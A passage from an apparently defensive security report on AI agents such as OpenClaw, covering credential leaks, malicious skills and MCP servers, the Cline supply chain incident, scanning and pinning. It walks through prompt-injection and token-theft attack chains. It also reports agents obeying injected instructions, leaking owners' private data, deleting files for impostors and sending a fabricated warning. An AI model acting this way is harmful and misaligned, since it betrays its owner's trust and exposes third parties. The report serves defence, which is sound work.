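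The agent's process can also reach credentials that nobody meant to give it. Many command-line tools save a login in the owner's home folder, where any program running under the owner's account can read it. Wrangler, Cloudflare's tool for managing its cloud services, still saves the login in a plaintext file by default, though since June 2026 users can choose to encrypt it and keep the encryption key in the operating system's password store (Cloudflare, 2026).

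OpenClaw's installer shows how easy such credentials are to find. Setup in version 2.0 looks for AI subscriptions and API keys already on the computer and, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, tests the chosen one before saving it. A malicious program with the same rights could do the same search.

### What the secret store in version 2.0 protects

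OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy* describes two kinds of entry in version 2.0's secret store. Once the owner has saved a "protected" secret, neither the control page nor the command that lists the store will show its value. OpenClaw passes an "agent-readable" secret in plaintext to commands that the agent runs on the gateway's machine. The agent can print that secret or send it elsewhere, so an owner who chooses this kind by mistake leaves the secret almost unprotected.

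The agent can ask for a protected secret by name. The owner then types the value into a masked prompt, and the gateway writes it straight to the store, so it never enters the conversation. This is safer than pasting a key into a chat, where it would become part of the model's context and the saved transcript.

The store protects secrets much less well against an attacker with shell access. It is a database file that only the gateway's operating-system account may open, but on a default installation the agent's commands run under that account. The file is also not encrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Register. OpenClaw's *Secrets* says that the store does not stop an agent with direct access to the machine from reading files, and that the sandbox is meant to prevent that. An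 attacker who can run arbitrary commands can therefore probably copy the protected secrets too.

Owners with stricter needs can keep secrets in an outside vault such as 1Password instead of a file. The gateway still has to fetch the secrets when it starts and, according to OpenClaw's *Secrets runtime model*, keeps the real values in memory. A malicious plugin runs inside the same process, so it may be able to read them.

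### Credentials that skills give away

An agent can leak a credential without anyone attacking it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured how often skills cause this. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills in a 12 February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, a large public marketplace.

1. They searched each skill's code and instructions for signs of credentials, then checked whether the skill did anything risky with them, such as printing them or sending them over the network. This left 3,156 candidates.
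2. They ran each candidate with Claude Code in its own container, which they had stocked with fake keys. Every key carried a unique mark, so the researchers could trace a leak to a particular skill.
3. They ran each skill three times on ordinary work and three times on material containing an injected instruction. In these tests, 1,427 skills did something suspicious.
4. Three reviewers compared what each of those skills did with what its documentation promised.

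The reviewers found that 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample, exposed credentials. They attributed 437 of these cases to carelessness and 83 to malice. Another 907 skills sent credentials only where their stated function required it.

Most of the carelessness came from ordinary debugging, and printed credentials accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. Programmers often print a value to check it, then forget to remove the line. This does little harm on a programmer's own screen, but when an agent runs the program, the printed value enters the model's context. An attacker who injects text later in the same session can then instruct the model to repeat it. One skill for Google Workspace printed both an access token and a refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens when the old one expires.

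A printed key enters the model's context and usually reaches the company that hosts the model, but a thief still needs a way to get it out. Chen and colleagues count 466 of the 520 skills as exploitable and describe them as leaking during normal execution. But they also classify 237 of the 520 as behaving normally until the researchers injected an instruction, so the danger from those skills depends on how often the model follows such instructions.

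Of the 437 carelessly written skills, 107 had real credentials in their files that anyone who downloaded the skill could read. In about 72% of these cases, the project's history contained signs that a programmer had used an AI coding assistant. Chen and colleagues suggest that assistants spread the practice of putting credentials in files, but they don't report how common such signs are among skills without exposed credentials, so the figure can't show that assistants made the problem worse.

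The sample came from one marketplace, and the rate on ClawHub may differ. The study could also have missed leaks because it analyzed only Python and JavaScript code in depth. Its two-minute tests also might not have detected a skill that waits before acting.

### Malware that reads the files

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, cookies and other valuable files from a computer and sends them to its operator. In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a security firm that tracks such infections, reported one that had taken a victim's OpenClaw files. The thief obtained:

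- the main configuration file, with the gateway's token
- a file containing the private key that identifies the victim's device to OpenClaw
- the file describing the agent's personality, and its memory files

The malware took OpenClaw's folder in a general sweep for certain file extensions and folder names, without targeting OpenClaw specifically. Hudson Rock's technology chief, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have been able to buy ready-made since 2018. The theft involved no prompt injection, so a model more resistant to such attacks would not have prevented it.

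Hudson Rock notes that the thief could use the token to connect from elsewhere only if the victim's gateway was reachable from outside, which it isn't by default. The firm says the device key might get past checks on trusted devices, but didn't demonstrate this. Its warning of a "total compromise" of the victim's digital identity comes from an automated assessment by its own AI system.

Hudson Rock expects that the memory files held daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. The owner can't revoke these the way they can a token, and a thief could use them to write a convincing message to the owner's colleagues. Malware on the same machine could have taken browser passwords anyway, so the agent didn't create the risk, but it had gathered a lot of private material into one folder.

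Hudson Rock has since reported a "surge" in infections designed specifically to collect OpenClaw's configuration files. It gives no figures for the increase, though criminals have an obvious reason to target these files.

### Control pages open to the internet

The simplest takeover doesn't require stealing credentials first. In a case recorded by MITRE, a researcher found hundreds of agent control pages open on the public internet on 25 January 2026, and the agents carried out requests typed into the chat window. An attacker wouldn't have needed to trick the model, because the requests came through the same chat window the owner uses.

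Later counts were far higher. SecurityScorecard, a firm that rates companies' security, counted more than 28,000 exposed OpenClaw instances in February. The two figures are a poor measure of how quickly exposure grew, because "exposed" can mean several things. A scanner that looks for a recognisable login page counts every gateway that responds, including those a stranger couldn't get into, while a researcher who tries to get in counts only the open ones. A scan that runs for weeks may also count one machine several times if its address changes. Only the number of gateways that strangers can get into directly measures the danger to owners, and that number is the hardest to obtain legally.

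Help Net Security reports that setup in OpenClaw 2.0 blocks any installation that would put the agent on a network without a login. That should prevent many new cases.

### The one-click attack

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. In early 2026, two attacks got around this by using the owner's web browser, which runs on the same computer.

The first is the one-click attack among MITRE's cases, which exploits CVE-2026-25253. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains how one of the flaw's discoverers built the attack.

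1. OpenClaw's control page accepted the address of a gateway from the link that opened the page. It saved the address, connected at once and sent the owner's token as part of the connection. A link that named the attacker's server therefore delivered the token to the attacker.
2. The token alone was no use against a gateway that accepted only local connections. But the attacker's web page could run a script in the owner's browser, and the script could connect to the gateway from there. Browsers restrict most contact between a website and another server, but they leave it to the server to check this type of connection, known as a WebSocket. OpenClaw didn't check which site was connecting.
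3. The script logged in with the stolen token, which carried administrator's rights. It turned off the approval prompts and moved the agent's commands out of the container and onto the owner's machine.
4. It then ran a command. The researcher's only created a harmless file.

The owner only had to visit a page, and the rest of the attack took milliseconds. The attack did not require a flaw in the sandbox, because anyone with the token could turn the sandbox off. Someone who obtains an owner's login can likewise remove any other restriction that the owner can remove by logging in.

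*CVE-2026-25253*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute INCIBE, scores the flaw at 8.8 out of 10 and lists all OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 as affected. MITRE's entry of the same name includes a 3 February assessment by the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which rated the flaw's technical impact as "total" and recorded a published demonstration but no attacks on real victims. OpenClaw's fix made the control page ask the owner before connecting to a new gateway. depthfirst advised anyone who suspected a leak to replace their tokens.

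### ClawJacked

The fix stopped the control page from leaking the token, but websites could still connect to the local gateway. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes ClawJacked, an attack that used such a connection about four weeks later.

An owner could protect the gateway with either a long random token or a password. If the owner chose a password, a malicious web page could guess it. OpenClaw limited how often outsiders could guess, but exempted connections from the same machine and didn't log their failed attempts. Oasis Security managed hundreds of guesses a second from a browser tab. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the attacker's script as a trusted device without asking the owner, again because the connection was local. The script could then question the agent, read its settings and logs, and run commands on connected devices.

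The attack worked only against easily guessed passwords. At 500 guesses a second, trying a list of 100,000 common passwords takes a little over three minutes. Trying every combination of eight lowercase letters would take about 13 years, and the owner would have to keep the page open throughout. Guessing a random token this way was not feasible.

This condition explains why assessments of the flaw differ. Oasis Security calls the result equivalent to full compromise of a developer's workstation, and OpenClaw's team rated the flaw as high severity. GitLab's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, calls it "serious, but conditional" and gives it a medium score of 4.7. That score looks too low because it was calculated as if the attacker learned nothing confidential, yet Oasis Security's attacker could read the agent's settings and ask it about the owner's private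 messages. OpenClaw released a fix within a day, in version 2026.2.25.

Both attacks relied on the mistaken assumption that a connection from the owner's computer comes from the owner. Keeping the gateway off the internet still helps, because it shuts out anyone who can't get a page to load in the owner's browser. But the gateway also needs a login that is hard to guess and a check on which website is connecting.

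### A perfect sandbox with one cloud key

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads customers' feedback and uploads a weekly summary to cloud storage. The agent's container has no flaws and holds none of the company's files. The agent has a single cloud key, which an employee copied from the company's main account because that was the quickest way to get uploads working.

At ten o'clock the agent reads feedback containing an injected instruction and sends the key to an attacker's server. A minute later the attacker uses the key from their own computer to copy the company's customer records. At half past ten an employee notices something odd and deletes the container.

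The sandbox kept the attacker off the company's machines, and deleting the container removed the process they controlled, but it didn't cancel the key. The customer records were in the cloud account, and the cloud provider accepts the key from anyone who presents it. The attacker can still copy records at eleven o'clock, and can use the key to create a second one in case the company revokes the first.

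A network rule that allowed connections only to the cloud provider would stop the agent from sending the key to the attacker's server, but the agent could still follow an instruction to delete the customer records. If the attacker also has an account with that provider, the agent might be able to copy the records there. The company would have done better to give the agent a key that could only add files to the folder of summaries.

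### Short-lived tokens, brokers and rotation

The company could limit its loss by restricting what the key permits, making it expire sooner, or keeping it from the agent. To keep the key from the agent, the company could use a broker, which is software outside the agent's reach that holds the real key and adds it to approved requests. The table shows how these measures would apply to the example.

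| What the agent has | What an attacker can do during the session | What an attacker can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent key to the whole account | Anything in the account | The same, until the company revokes the key |
| Permanent key that can only add summaries | Upload false summaries | The same, until the company revokes the key |
| Token to the whole account, valid for 15 minutes | Anything in the account | Nothing once the token expires, except through any new keys the attacker created |
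| Whole-account key behind a broker | Anything the broker lets through | Nothing, except through any new keys the attacker created |
| Upload-only key behind a broker | Upload false summaries | Nothing |

Short-lived tokens mainly reduce how long a thief can use a stolen credential. If a company replaces a key every 90 days, a thief who steals it on a random day can use it for 45 days on average. With a 15-minute token, the average is seven and a half minutes. HashiCorp, which sells software for managing secrets, offers short-lived tokens as a replacement for permanent keys. But an agent that works overnight must be able to renew its token by itself, which makes whatever it uses for renewal worth stealing, such as the refresh token that the Google Workspace skill printed.

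Auth0, which sells login services, argues that OpenClaw needs delegation more than encryption. With delegation, the owner gives the agent its own limited permission instead of a copy of the owner's key. This suits the example well, because encrypting the cloud key on disk would not have protected it once the agent was using it. Delegation depends on services offering narrow permissions, and on owners choosing them even when broad ones are quicker to set up.

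OpenClaw includes an optional broker called the secret egress proxy. The agent's command receives an encrypted placeholder instead of the real key, and puts it where the key would go in a web request. The request passes through the broker, which checks whether the owner has approved this key for that exact destination. If so, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request. Otherwise, it refuses the request. An attacker who steals the placeholder can't use it anywhere else. When a command ends or the owner cancels it, the broker stops accepting its requests.

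The broker is off by default and doesn't work with OpenClaw's sandbox. According to OpenClaw, only commands that run directly on the gateway's machine can use it. Those commands can also read the owner's files, and probably the secret store itself. Unless the owner isolates the machine in some other way, they have to choose between keeping the key behind the broker and keeping the command in the sandbox.

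Other products combine a sandbox with a credential broker. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes a broker that runs outside Hermes Agent's Docker sandbox and swaps in the real keys as requests leave the sandbox. NVIDIA's *Which sandbox runtime handles model authentication at the gateway* describes a router in OpenShell that removes any model credentials the agent supplies and adds the real ones. Neither sandbox contains a copy of the brokered key for an attacker to steal.

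During a live session, though, the attacker may not need a copy of the credential. A broker checks each request's destination, but a request to delete the company's records goes to the same destination as a request to upload a summary. OpenClaw acknowledges that its broker does not prevent misuse of a service the owner has authorised. With a broker for a mail service, an attacker who controls the agent can read the inbox and send messages for as long as the session lasts. If the permitted service returns a credential, as a cloud provider does when someone creates a new key, the attacker gets the actual credential.

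A key broker also doesn't stop other private data from leaving. Unless the owner adds a list of permitted destinations, a request that contains no placeholder can go to any address. Even with a list, a program can bypass OpenClaw's broker and open its own connection. The sandbox's network rules have to limit where data can go, and narrow permissions or human approval have to limit what the agent can do.

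Rotation means issuing a new credential and revoking the old one so that a thief can no longer use it. Deleting a key from a file leaves every existing copy valid, and only the service that issued the key can disable them all. Chen and colleagues found credentials that developers had deleted from their skills still present in more than 50 copies of those projects made by other people.

An owner who uses OpenClaw's broker also has to stop any commands still running, because each one keeps the secrets it started with. Rotating keys does little while the attacker still controls the agent or the machine, because they can take the new key, or use it through the broker, just as they did with the old one.

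## Supply chain attacks through skills, tool servers and packages

A supply chain attack harms its victim through a component that the victim installs or updates, such as a skill, an MCP server or a software package. The owner or the agent fetches the harmful component, so the attacker doesn't have to steal a token or send the agent an email.

"Prompt injection" describes how text acts on a model, while "supply chain attack" describes how harmful material reaches the victim. Either can happen without the other. A tampered package can steal passwords during installation without fooling a model, and a stranger's email can hijack an agent whose owner has installed nothing. Using a model that is more resistant to prompt injection helps against the email but not the package.

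### The malicious skill

A malicious skill can combine malware with instructions that lead the agent to run it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) describes a December 2025 demonstration in which researchers at Cato CTRL built a skill for making GIF images. Once the user installed it, its instructions had the agent run a bundled script, which downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning ordinary output to the agent.

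That choice makes it harder to say whether the text is an injection. By installing the skill, the owner gives its author some authority to tell the agent how to make GIFs, but none to have it encrypt the disk. An instruction that serves to encrypt the disk is therefore an injection.

A model has trouble making this distinction. It can try to ignore instructions in an email, but a skill consists of instructions and is useless if the model ignores them. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) points out that defences based on separating instructions from data are less applicable to skills. CaMeL, for example, plans from the owner's request alone, whereas a skill is meant to add steps to the plan.

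### What a skill can do once loaded

Agents load a skill in stages. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, even if the owner never uses the skill. When the model judges a skill relevant to a request, it reads the rest of SKILL.md, and it opens supporting files only as needed. Li and colleagues note that a reviewer who skims the description and studies the instructions therefore pays the least attention to the text that always reaches the model.

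When the agent runs a bundled script, the script's output enters the context but its code normally doesn't. The model therefore decides to run the script without having read it, then judges the result by whatever the script prints. Outside a sandbox, the script has all the rights of the agent's process.

The skill standard lets an author list the tools a skill may use, but it doesn't require agents to enforce the list. Claude Code uses the list when it authorises tool use, while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents doesn't read it. An owner who relies on the list may have no protection after moving the skill to different software.

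### Updates after approval

An owner who installs a skill approves it based on its description and whatever else they read at the time. According to Li and colleagues, that approval carries over to later versions, so changed content needs no new approval. This can make an update more dangerous than a first install. People have a reason to inspect an unfamiliar skill, but few reread one that has worked for a month, and an attacker who changes it benefits from the trust of its existing users.

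Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a July 2026 campaign that worked this way. An attacker set up an imitation of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and copied its real skills. The copies were on the skills.sh marketplace by 5 July and were still harmless. On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that searched more than 100 places for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets. The main skill files still described legitimate work, and an agent would open the guide only if it needed to install Paperclip.

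By 2 August the skills' counters showed more than 1.7 million installs. This total includes repeat installs and adds together skills that refer to one another, so it doesn't measure the number of victims. Li and colleagues also classify the campaign as manipulating its ranking, so some installs may have been fake. The marketplace and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of a report, but a skill is a folder of files that people copy, and the standard has no way to recall the copies.

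An attacker can change what a skill does without updating it. In June the security firm AIR published a skill that directed agents to a documentation page, then changed the page after the skill had passed review. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AIR's version collected only the user's email address and, according to the firm, reached roughly 26,000 agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the submission and its review on GitHub, but cautions that AIR sells security products.

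Many legitimate skills have the same weakness. Li and colleagues report that AIR's researchers scanned 142,836 skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, refer to outside instructions that somebody could change later.

### ClawHavoc and later campaigns

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed that a high download count is weak evidence that a skill is safe. O'Reilly put a backdoor in a skill on OpenClaw's marketplace and inflated its count until it was the most downloaded skill there. In February the security firm Mitiga did something similar on skills.sh with a skill presented as a testing tool. Li and colleagues report that this skill copied a developer's entire codebase within four user interactions and left the audit log empty.

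Criminals were already publishing malicious skills on ClawHub. Around the end of January, the security firm Koi checked all 2,857 skills there and found that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills looked professional and offered things people wanted, such as cryptocurrency wallets and YouTube summaries. Crypto tools of all kinds accounted for 111 of them, and another 29 had names that someone might type by mistake when looking for ClawHub's own software.

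The documentation for most of the malicious skills said that the skill needed another program and gave directions for installing it. On Windows, the program was a trojan that could record keystrokes. On a Mac, it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It steals browser passwords, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Either a person or an agent could follow the directions, so the attack didn't depend on fooling a model.

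Two of the six other malicious skills were working betting-market tools that opened a connection to the attacker during an ordinary search. Someone who checked only the installation steps would have missed the connection.

By 16 February Koi had raised its count to 824, out of more than 10,700 skills. Li and colleagues report that Antiy, another security firm, had attributed at least 1,184 skills to the campaign by 5 February. Antiy traced them to 12 accounts, one of which had published 677. Publishing required only a SKILL.md file and an account more than a week old.

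ClawHub responded by scanning skills and blocking those flagged as malicious. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined the marketplace between February and May and found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two installed Mac password stealers using the same lure as ClawHavoc, and one delivered malware from the original wave.

The remaining two made money through the agents' own actions, without malware or stolen passwords. One posed as an adviser on foreign banks and brokers. Each time it ran, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's server and told the agent to recommend them through links that paid the publisher. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to launch a new token.

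Attacks through skills have continued into the autumn. According to iFynx's *TrojanPony* (2026), AIR counted 487 code repositories and 413 copies of fake "improved" skills for coding agents, which had been spreading a Windows trojan since July. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one copy was still listed on skills.sh after passing three security scans.

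### Vulnerable skills and malicious skills

Published estimates of the share of bad skills run from less than 1% to more than a third. The range is wide largely because some estimates count malicious skills, whose authors intend harm, while others count vulnerable skills, which have weaknesses that could lead to harm but may be due to carelessness.

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They analysed the 31,132 that remained after removing duplicates, very short skills and those no longer available. Their software, which combined fixed rules and language models, marked 26.1% of these as vulnerable. That label covers malware, careless code and risky habits, because the software can't reliably distinguish them. A skill can be marked vulnerable just for installing a package without specifying its exact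 version. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because such testing involves risky actions.

In the same study, the software found patterns strongly suggesting malicious intent in 5.2% of skills. This is closer to a malware rate, but these are the software's classifications, not confirmed attacks. On 200 hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the software's "vulnerable" verdicts were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

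*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a scan of 3,984 skills by the security firm Snyk in early February, covering all of ClawHub and the 100 most used skills on skills.sh. The scanner found a critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%). The researchers then checked flagged skills by hand and confirmed 76 as malicious. That count is a minimum, because they say they didn't have time to review every flagged skill.

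All 76 confirmed skills contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. According to the researchers, the text prepares the agent to accept code that a person would reject, and the code then does what text alone can't. Skills that rely on text alone may be underrepresented, since the team confirmed only what its scanner had flagged. Classifying a skill as malicious was also sometimes a matter of judgement. The report describes two of the eight confirmed skills still available when it came out as doing nothing malicious as such, though they tried to break down the agent's safety rules.

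In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned a much larger set of 66,157 skills from ClawHub. They ran or read the suspicious ones and confirmed 627 as malicious.

| Count | Skills examined | What the number means | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 31,132 | Vulnerable, whether through malice or carelessness | 8,126 | 26.1% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Critical issue, according to a scanner | 534 | 13.4% |
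| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | Confirmed malicious | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, start of February | 2,857 | Malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, 16 February | More than 10,700 | Malicious | 824 | About 8% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 | Confirmed malicious | 627 | 0.9% |

The share of ClawHub skills that are malicious has probably fallen since February, although the counting methods differ too much to say by how much. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reports that the number of malicious skills across several marketplaces rose from about 600 in March to more than 3,000 in May. But the number of skills scanned rose from 60,000 to nearly 900,000, so the malicious share also fell there, from about 1% to a third of 1%.

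A skill picked at random is therefore unlikely to be malicious, but owners choose skills by searching for popular tools and sorting by downloads. Attackers exploit this by imitating the names of popular tools and inflating download counts.

### How often models obey a malicious skill

Schmotz and colleagues measured what happens after installation by adding harmful instructions to 23 otherwise legitimate skills and giving coding agents ordinary tasks that used them. The table shows the results for instructions that no agent should ever follow, such as deleting the whole file system or encrypting the user's documents and sending the password to a stranger. The last column shows how many of 36 such instructions worked at least once when the researchers tried five positions in the file. That column covers a different set of instructions, so the two columns are only roughly comparable.

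| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Instructions that worked in at least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, did best, so more capable models weren't always safer. OpenAI's general model also did much better than its coding version.

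Other instructions, such as to back up each finished presentation to an outside server, were harmful only in some circumstances. With no guidance on whether the action was allowed, agents complied between 41% (Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the time. Not all of this compliance should count as failure, because some companies want such backups. Forbidding the action in the system prompt usually lowered the rate but didn't bring it to zero.

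Attackers succeeded more often when they moved the harmful part into a script. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for the ambiguous instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for the plainly harmful ones. In many cases the model ran the script without checking it.

These models date from early 2026 or before. Newer ones resist other kinds of injection much better, but there is less evidence that they resist injection through skills. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) cites an automated attack that rewrites a skill until the agent complies. It succeeded between 34% and 57% of the time against the later Sonnet 4.6.

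### The Cline incident

In February 2026 a single weakness in the way the coding agent Cline's developers handled bug reports put another program on their users' computers. Willison's account, based on the work of the security researcher Adnan Khan, gives the chain of causes:

1. Cline's developers had an AI agent sort new bug reports. Anyone could file a report, and the agent could run shell commands.
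2. An instruction in a report's title could therefore make the agent run an attacker's code. The sorting job held no publishing secrets, so the damage might have ended there.
3. But the sorting job shared stored files with the job that built the nightly release. Code running in the first could leave files that the second would load.
4. The release job did hold publishing secrets, including those for npm, and the planted files could steal them.
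5. An anonymous attacker published a tampered version of Cline with genuine credentials. Installing it also installed OpenClaw.

A prompt injection thus led to arbitrary command execution, then credential theft, then a supply chain attack. The people who installed the tampered version could not have prevented the injection, even by choosing their own models more carefully, because it had worked on someone else's agent.

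The developers could have stopped the attack at several points. An agent that sorts bug reports only needs to read and label them, which doesn't require a shell. Keeping the two jobs' files separate would have confined the attacker to a job with nothing worth stealing.

OpenClaw is legitimate software, and installing it doesn't by itself give an attacker control. Installing it without permission was still serious, because an OpenClaw agent runs commands without approval by default.

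### Tool servers and ordinary packages

An MCP server provides a description of each of its tools, which enters the model's context before the user asks for anything. In 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer of Invariant Labs, a security firm, showed how a description could carry an attack. Their server offered a tool for adding two numbers, and its description included instructions for the model to read private files, including an SSH key, and pass their contents to the server as an extra argument. The model sent the key, and the user still received the correct sum.

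This attack needs no malicious code on the owner's machine, because the model reads the file with its ordinary tools and sends it in a valid tool call. If the server runs elsewhere, its operator can also change the tool description after the owner has approved it. Liu and colleagues cite one estimate that 5.5% of MCP servers had poisoned tool descriptions, which suggests the technique isn't confined to demonstrations.

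Criminals also use MCP servers as bait for conventional malware. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub, of which more than 800 posed as skills or MCP servers. Public AI catalogues listed these fake skills and servers more than 600 times.

A skill can tell an agent to install an ordinary software package that contains an attack. In the July campaign, the attacker also imitated Browser Use, another AI tool, and published a package on PyPI, the main registry for Python software. A matching skill told agents to install it. The package searched for credentials as soon as a program loaded its helper file.

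Researchers spotted that package in under two hours and a second one within an hour, according to Zenity Labs. The same attacker's malicious skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared on a list of trending skills. Package registries have had years to build a community that watches new uploads, unlike skill marketplaces. PyPI still recorded downloads of both packages until 26 July, so quick detection didn't immediately stop people from installing them.

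### Scanning

ClawHub scans skills with VirusTotal, which checks for known malware and has a language model read the code. It also uses a second model that follows OpenClaw's own instructions. Skills.sh uses three outside scanners. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (Trail of Bits, 2026) reports that the company's engineers got overtly malicious skills past all of these scanners, and that three of their four test skills took less than an hour to make. An attacker can keep changing a skill and testing it against a public scanner until it passes, then publish only that version.

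Scanners that look only for fixed patterns are the weakest. In a benchmark of nearly 8,000 skills that Mecca and colleagues cite, these scanners caught 21% to 35% of attacks that used prompt injection or took control of the agent, while scanners built on language models caught up to 98%. Mecca and colleagues' own scanner found all 345 planted attacks, but the test set was fixed and the attackers couldn't try again after failing.

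False alarms are the other difficulty. Zhao and colleagues tested their scanner on 117 malicious and 117 harmless skills. It caught 95.2% of the malicious ones, and 80.2% of its alarms were correct. It follows that it also flagged a share of the harmless skills equal to

0.952 × (1 − 0.802) / 0.802 ≈ 0.235

or about 23.5%. In a real marketplace, harmless skills vastly outnumber malicious ones. If the same error rates applied to the 66,157 skills from ClawHub, and only the 627 confirmed ones were malicious, the scanner would flag about 600 malicious skills and 15,400 harmless ones. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. The harmless skills in the test may have been unusually hard to judge, in which case the real figure would be better.

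Mecca and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of 98,380 skills, in which the first scan flagged 4,287 and later checks confirmed 157 of those, also just under 4%. A marketplace that blocked every flagged skill would anger many honest authors, and one that reviewed each by hand would need a large staff. Trail of Bits adds that legitimate skills sometimes do alarming things for good reasons. Anthropic's skills for Office documents, for example, include a workaround that would look highly suspicious from an unknown author.

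Scanning is still worthwhile because it easily removes known malware and makes low-effort copies of ClawHavoc harder to publish. But a "pass" means only that the scanner found nothing, and an owner who treats it as approval may check less carefully than before.

### Version pinning and signing

Pinning means installing one fixed version of a component and keeping it until the owner decides to change it. A strong pin also records a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the files, so software can detect any alteration. A publisher signs files by attaching a cryptographic signature, which shows who released them and that nobody has altered them since.

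| Attack | Would pinning have helped? | Would signing have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc, malicious from the start | No | Only against imitation, and only if owners checked the publisher |
| Paperclip imitation, malicious after six days | Yes, for anyone who had pinned the harmless version | Only if owners knew the real publisher |
| AIR's skill, with a linked page that changed | No, because the skill's files stayed the same | No |
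| Tampered release of Cline | Yes, for anyone who stayed on an earlier version | Only if the signing key was out of the attacker's reach |

Pinning a skill to a fixed version doesn't pin the packages its scripts install. Li and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep in which a skill's script asked for a package without specifying a version. The attacker could publish a malicious version months later, and the script would install it on its next run. A reviewer could have read every file in the skill and the package and found nothing, because the harmful code didn't exist yet. Skill authors can prevent this with little effort by pinning the packages too.

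Pinning also delays security fixes. An owner who pins has to review updates from time to time, and one with 50 skills may soon start accepting them unread. Li and colleagues suggest asking for new approval only when an update changes a skill substantially, though this would require a definition of "substantially" that attackers couldn't evade by making smaller changes.

Marketplaces could require signatures under the existing skill standard, but tying an owner's approval to one version would mean changing both the standard and the agents that use it.

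Trail of Bits advises against using public marketplaces for agents in sensitive settings. It recommends that organisations keep their own small collection of reviewed skills, pin the versions and control who can change them. This is practical for a company but harder for a home user, who may not be able to judge a script. Home users can still do without most skills, and a skill that contains only instructions, with no scripts, packages or outside links, is short enough to read in full before installing.

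## How a compromise spreads through messages and survives a restart

An attacker who controls only an agent's shell can act on one machine and whatever it can connect to. If the agent also has message accounts, the attacker can act on the people and the other agents that deal with its owner. Messaging adds four things to a shell:

- Strangers can reach the agent. Anyone who knows an email address can put text in its context.
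- The agent can write in its owner's name. A colleague who would ignore a stranger's request for a payment may act on the same request from the owner's account.
- The agent may see one-time login codes, which many services send by email or text message. An attacker who already has a password can request a code and have the agent pass it on. Codes from an app on the owner's phone stay out of the agent's reach.
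- Messages can carry private data out, or carry the attacker's instructions to another agent.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of six OpenClaw agents in February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, access to a Discord chat server and an unrestricted shell. Four ran the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to break them. The paper reports eleven case studies, listed here in their original order.

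| What happened | Did an agent obey a non-owner? |
|---|---|
| To get rid of one email, an agent wiped its own mail set-up | Partly: a non-owner approved the step, but the agent proposed it |
| An agent handed over 124 email records and the text of nine emails | Yes |
| An agent disclosed its owner's Social Security number, bank account and medical details | Yes |
| Two agents exchanged messages for about an hour, and one left scripts running with no end | Partly: a non-owner made the requests, but didn't ask for endless scripts |
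| Ten large attachments put the mail server out of action | Partly: agents also kept ever-growing files at a non-owner's request |
| Kimi's provider cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects | No |
| An agent deleted records and stopped answering other users to placate an angry researcher | Yes |
| An agent accepted an impostor as its owner and deleted its own files | Yes |
| One agent taught another to download research papers | No, and it did no harm |
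| An agent followed a rulebook that a non-owner could edit | Yes |
| An agent sent a fabricated warning about a named person to all its email contacts | Yes |

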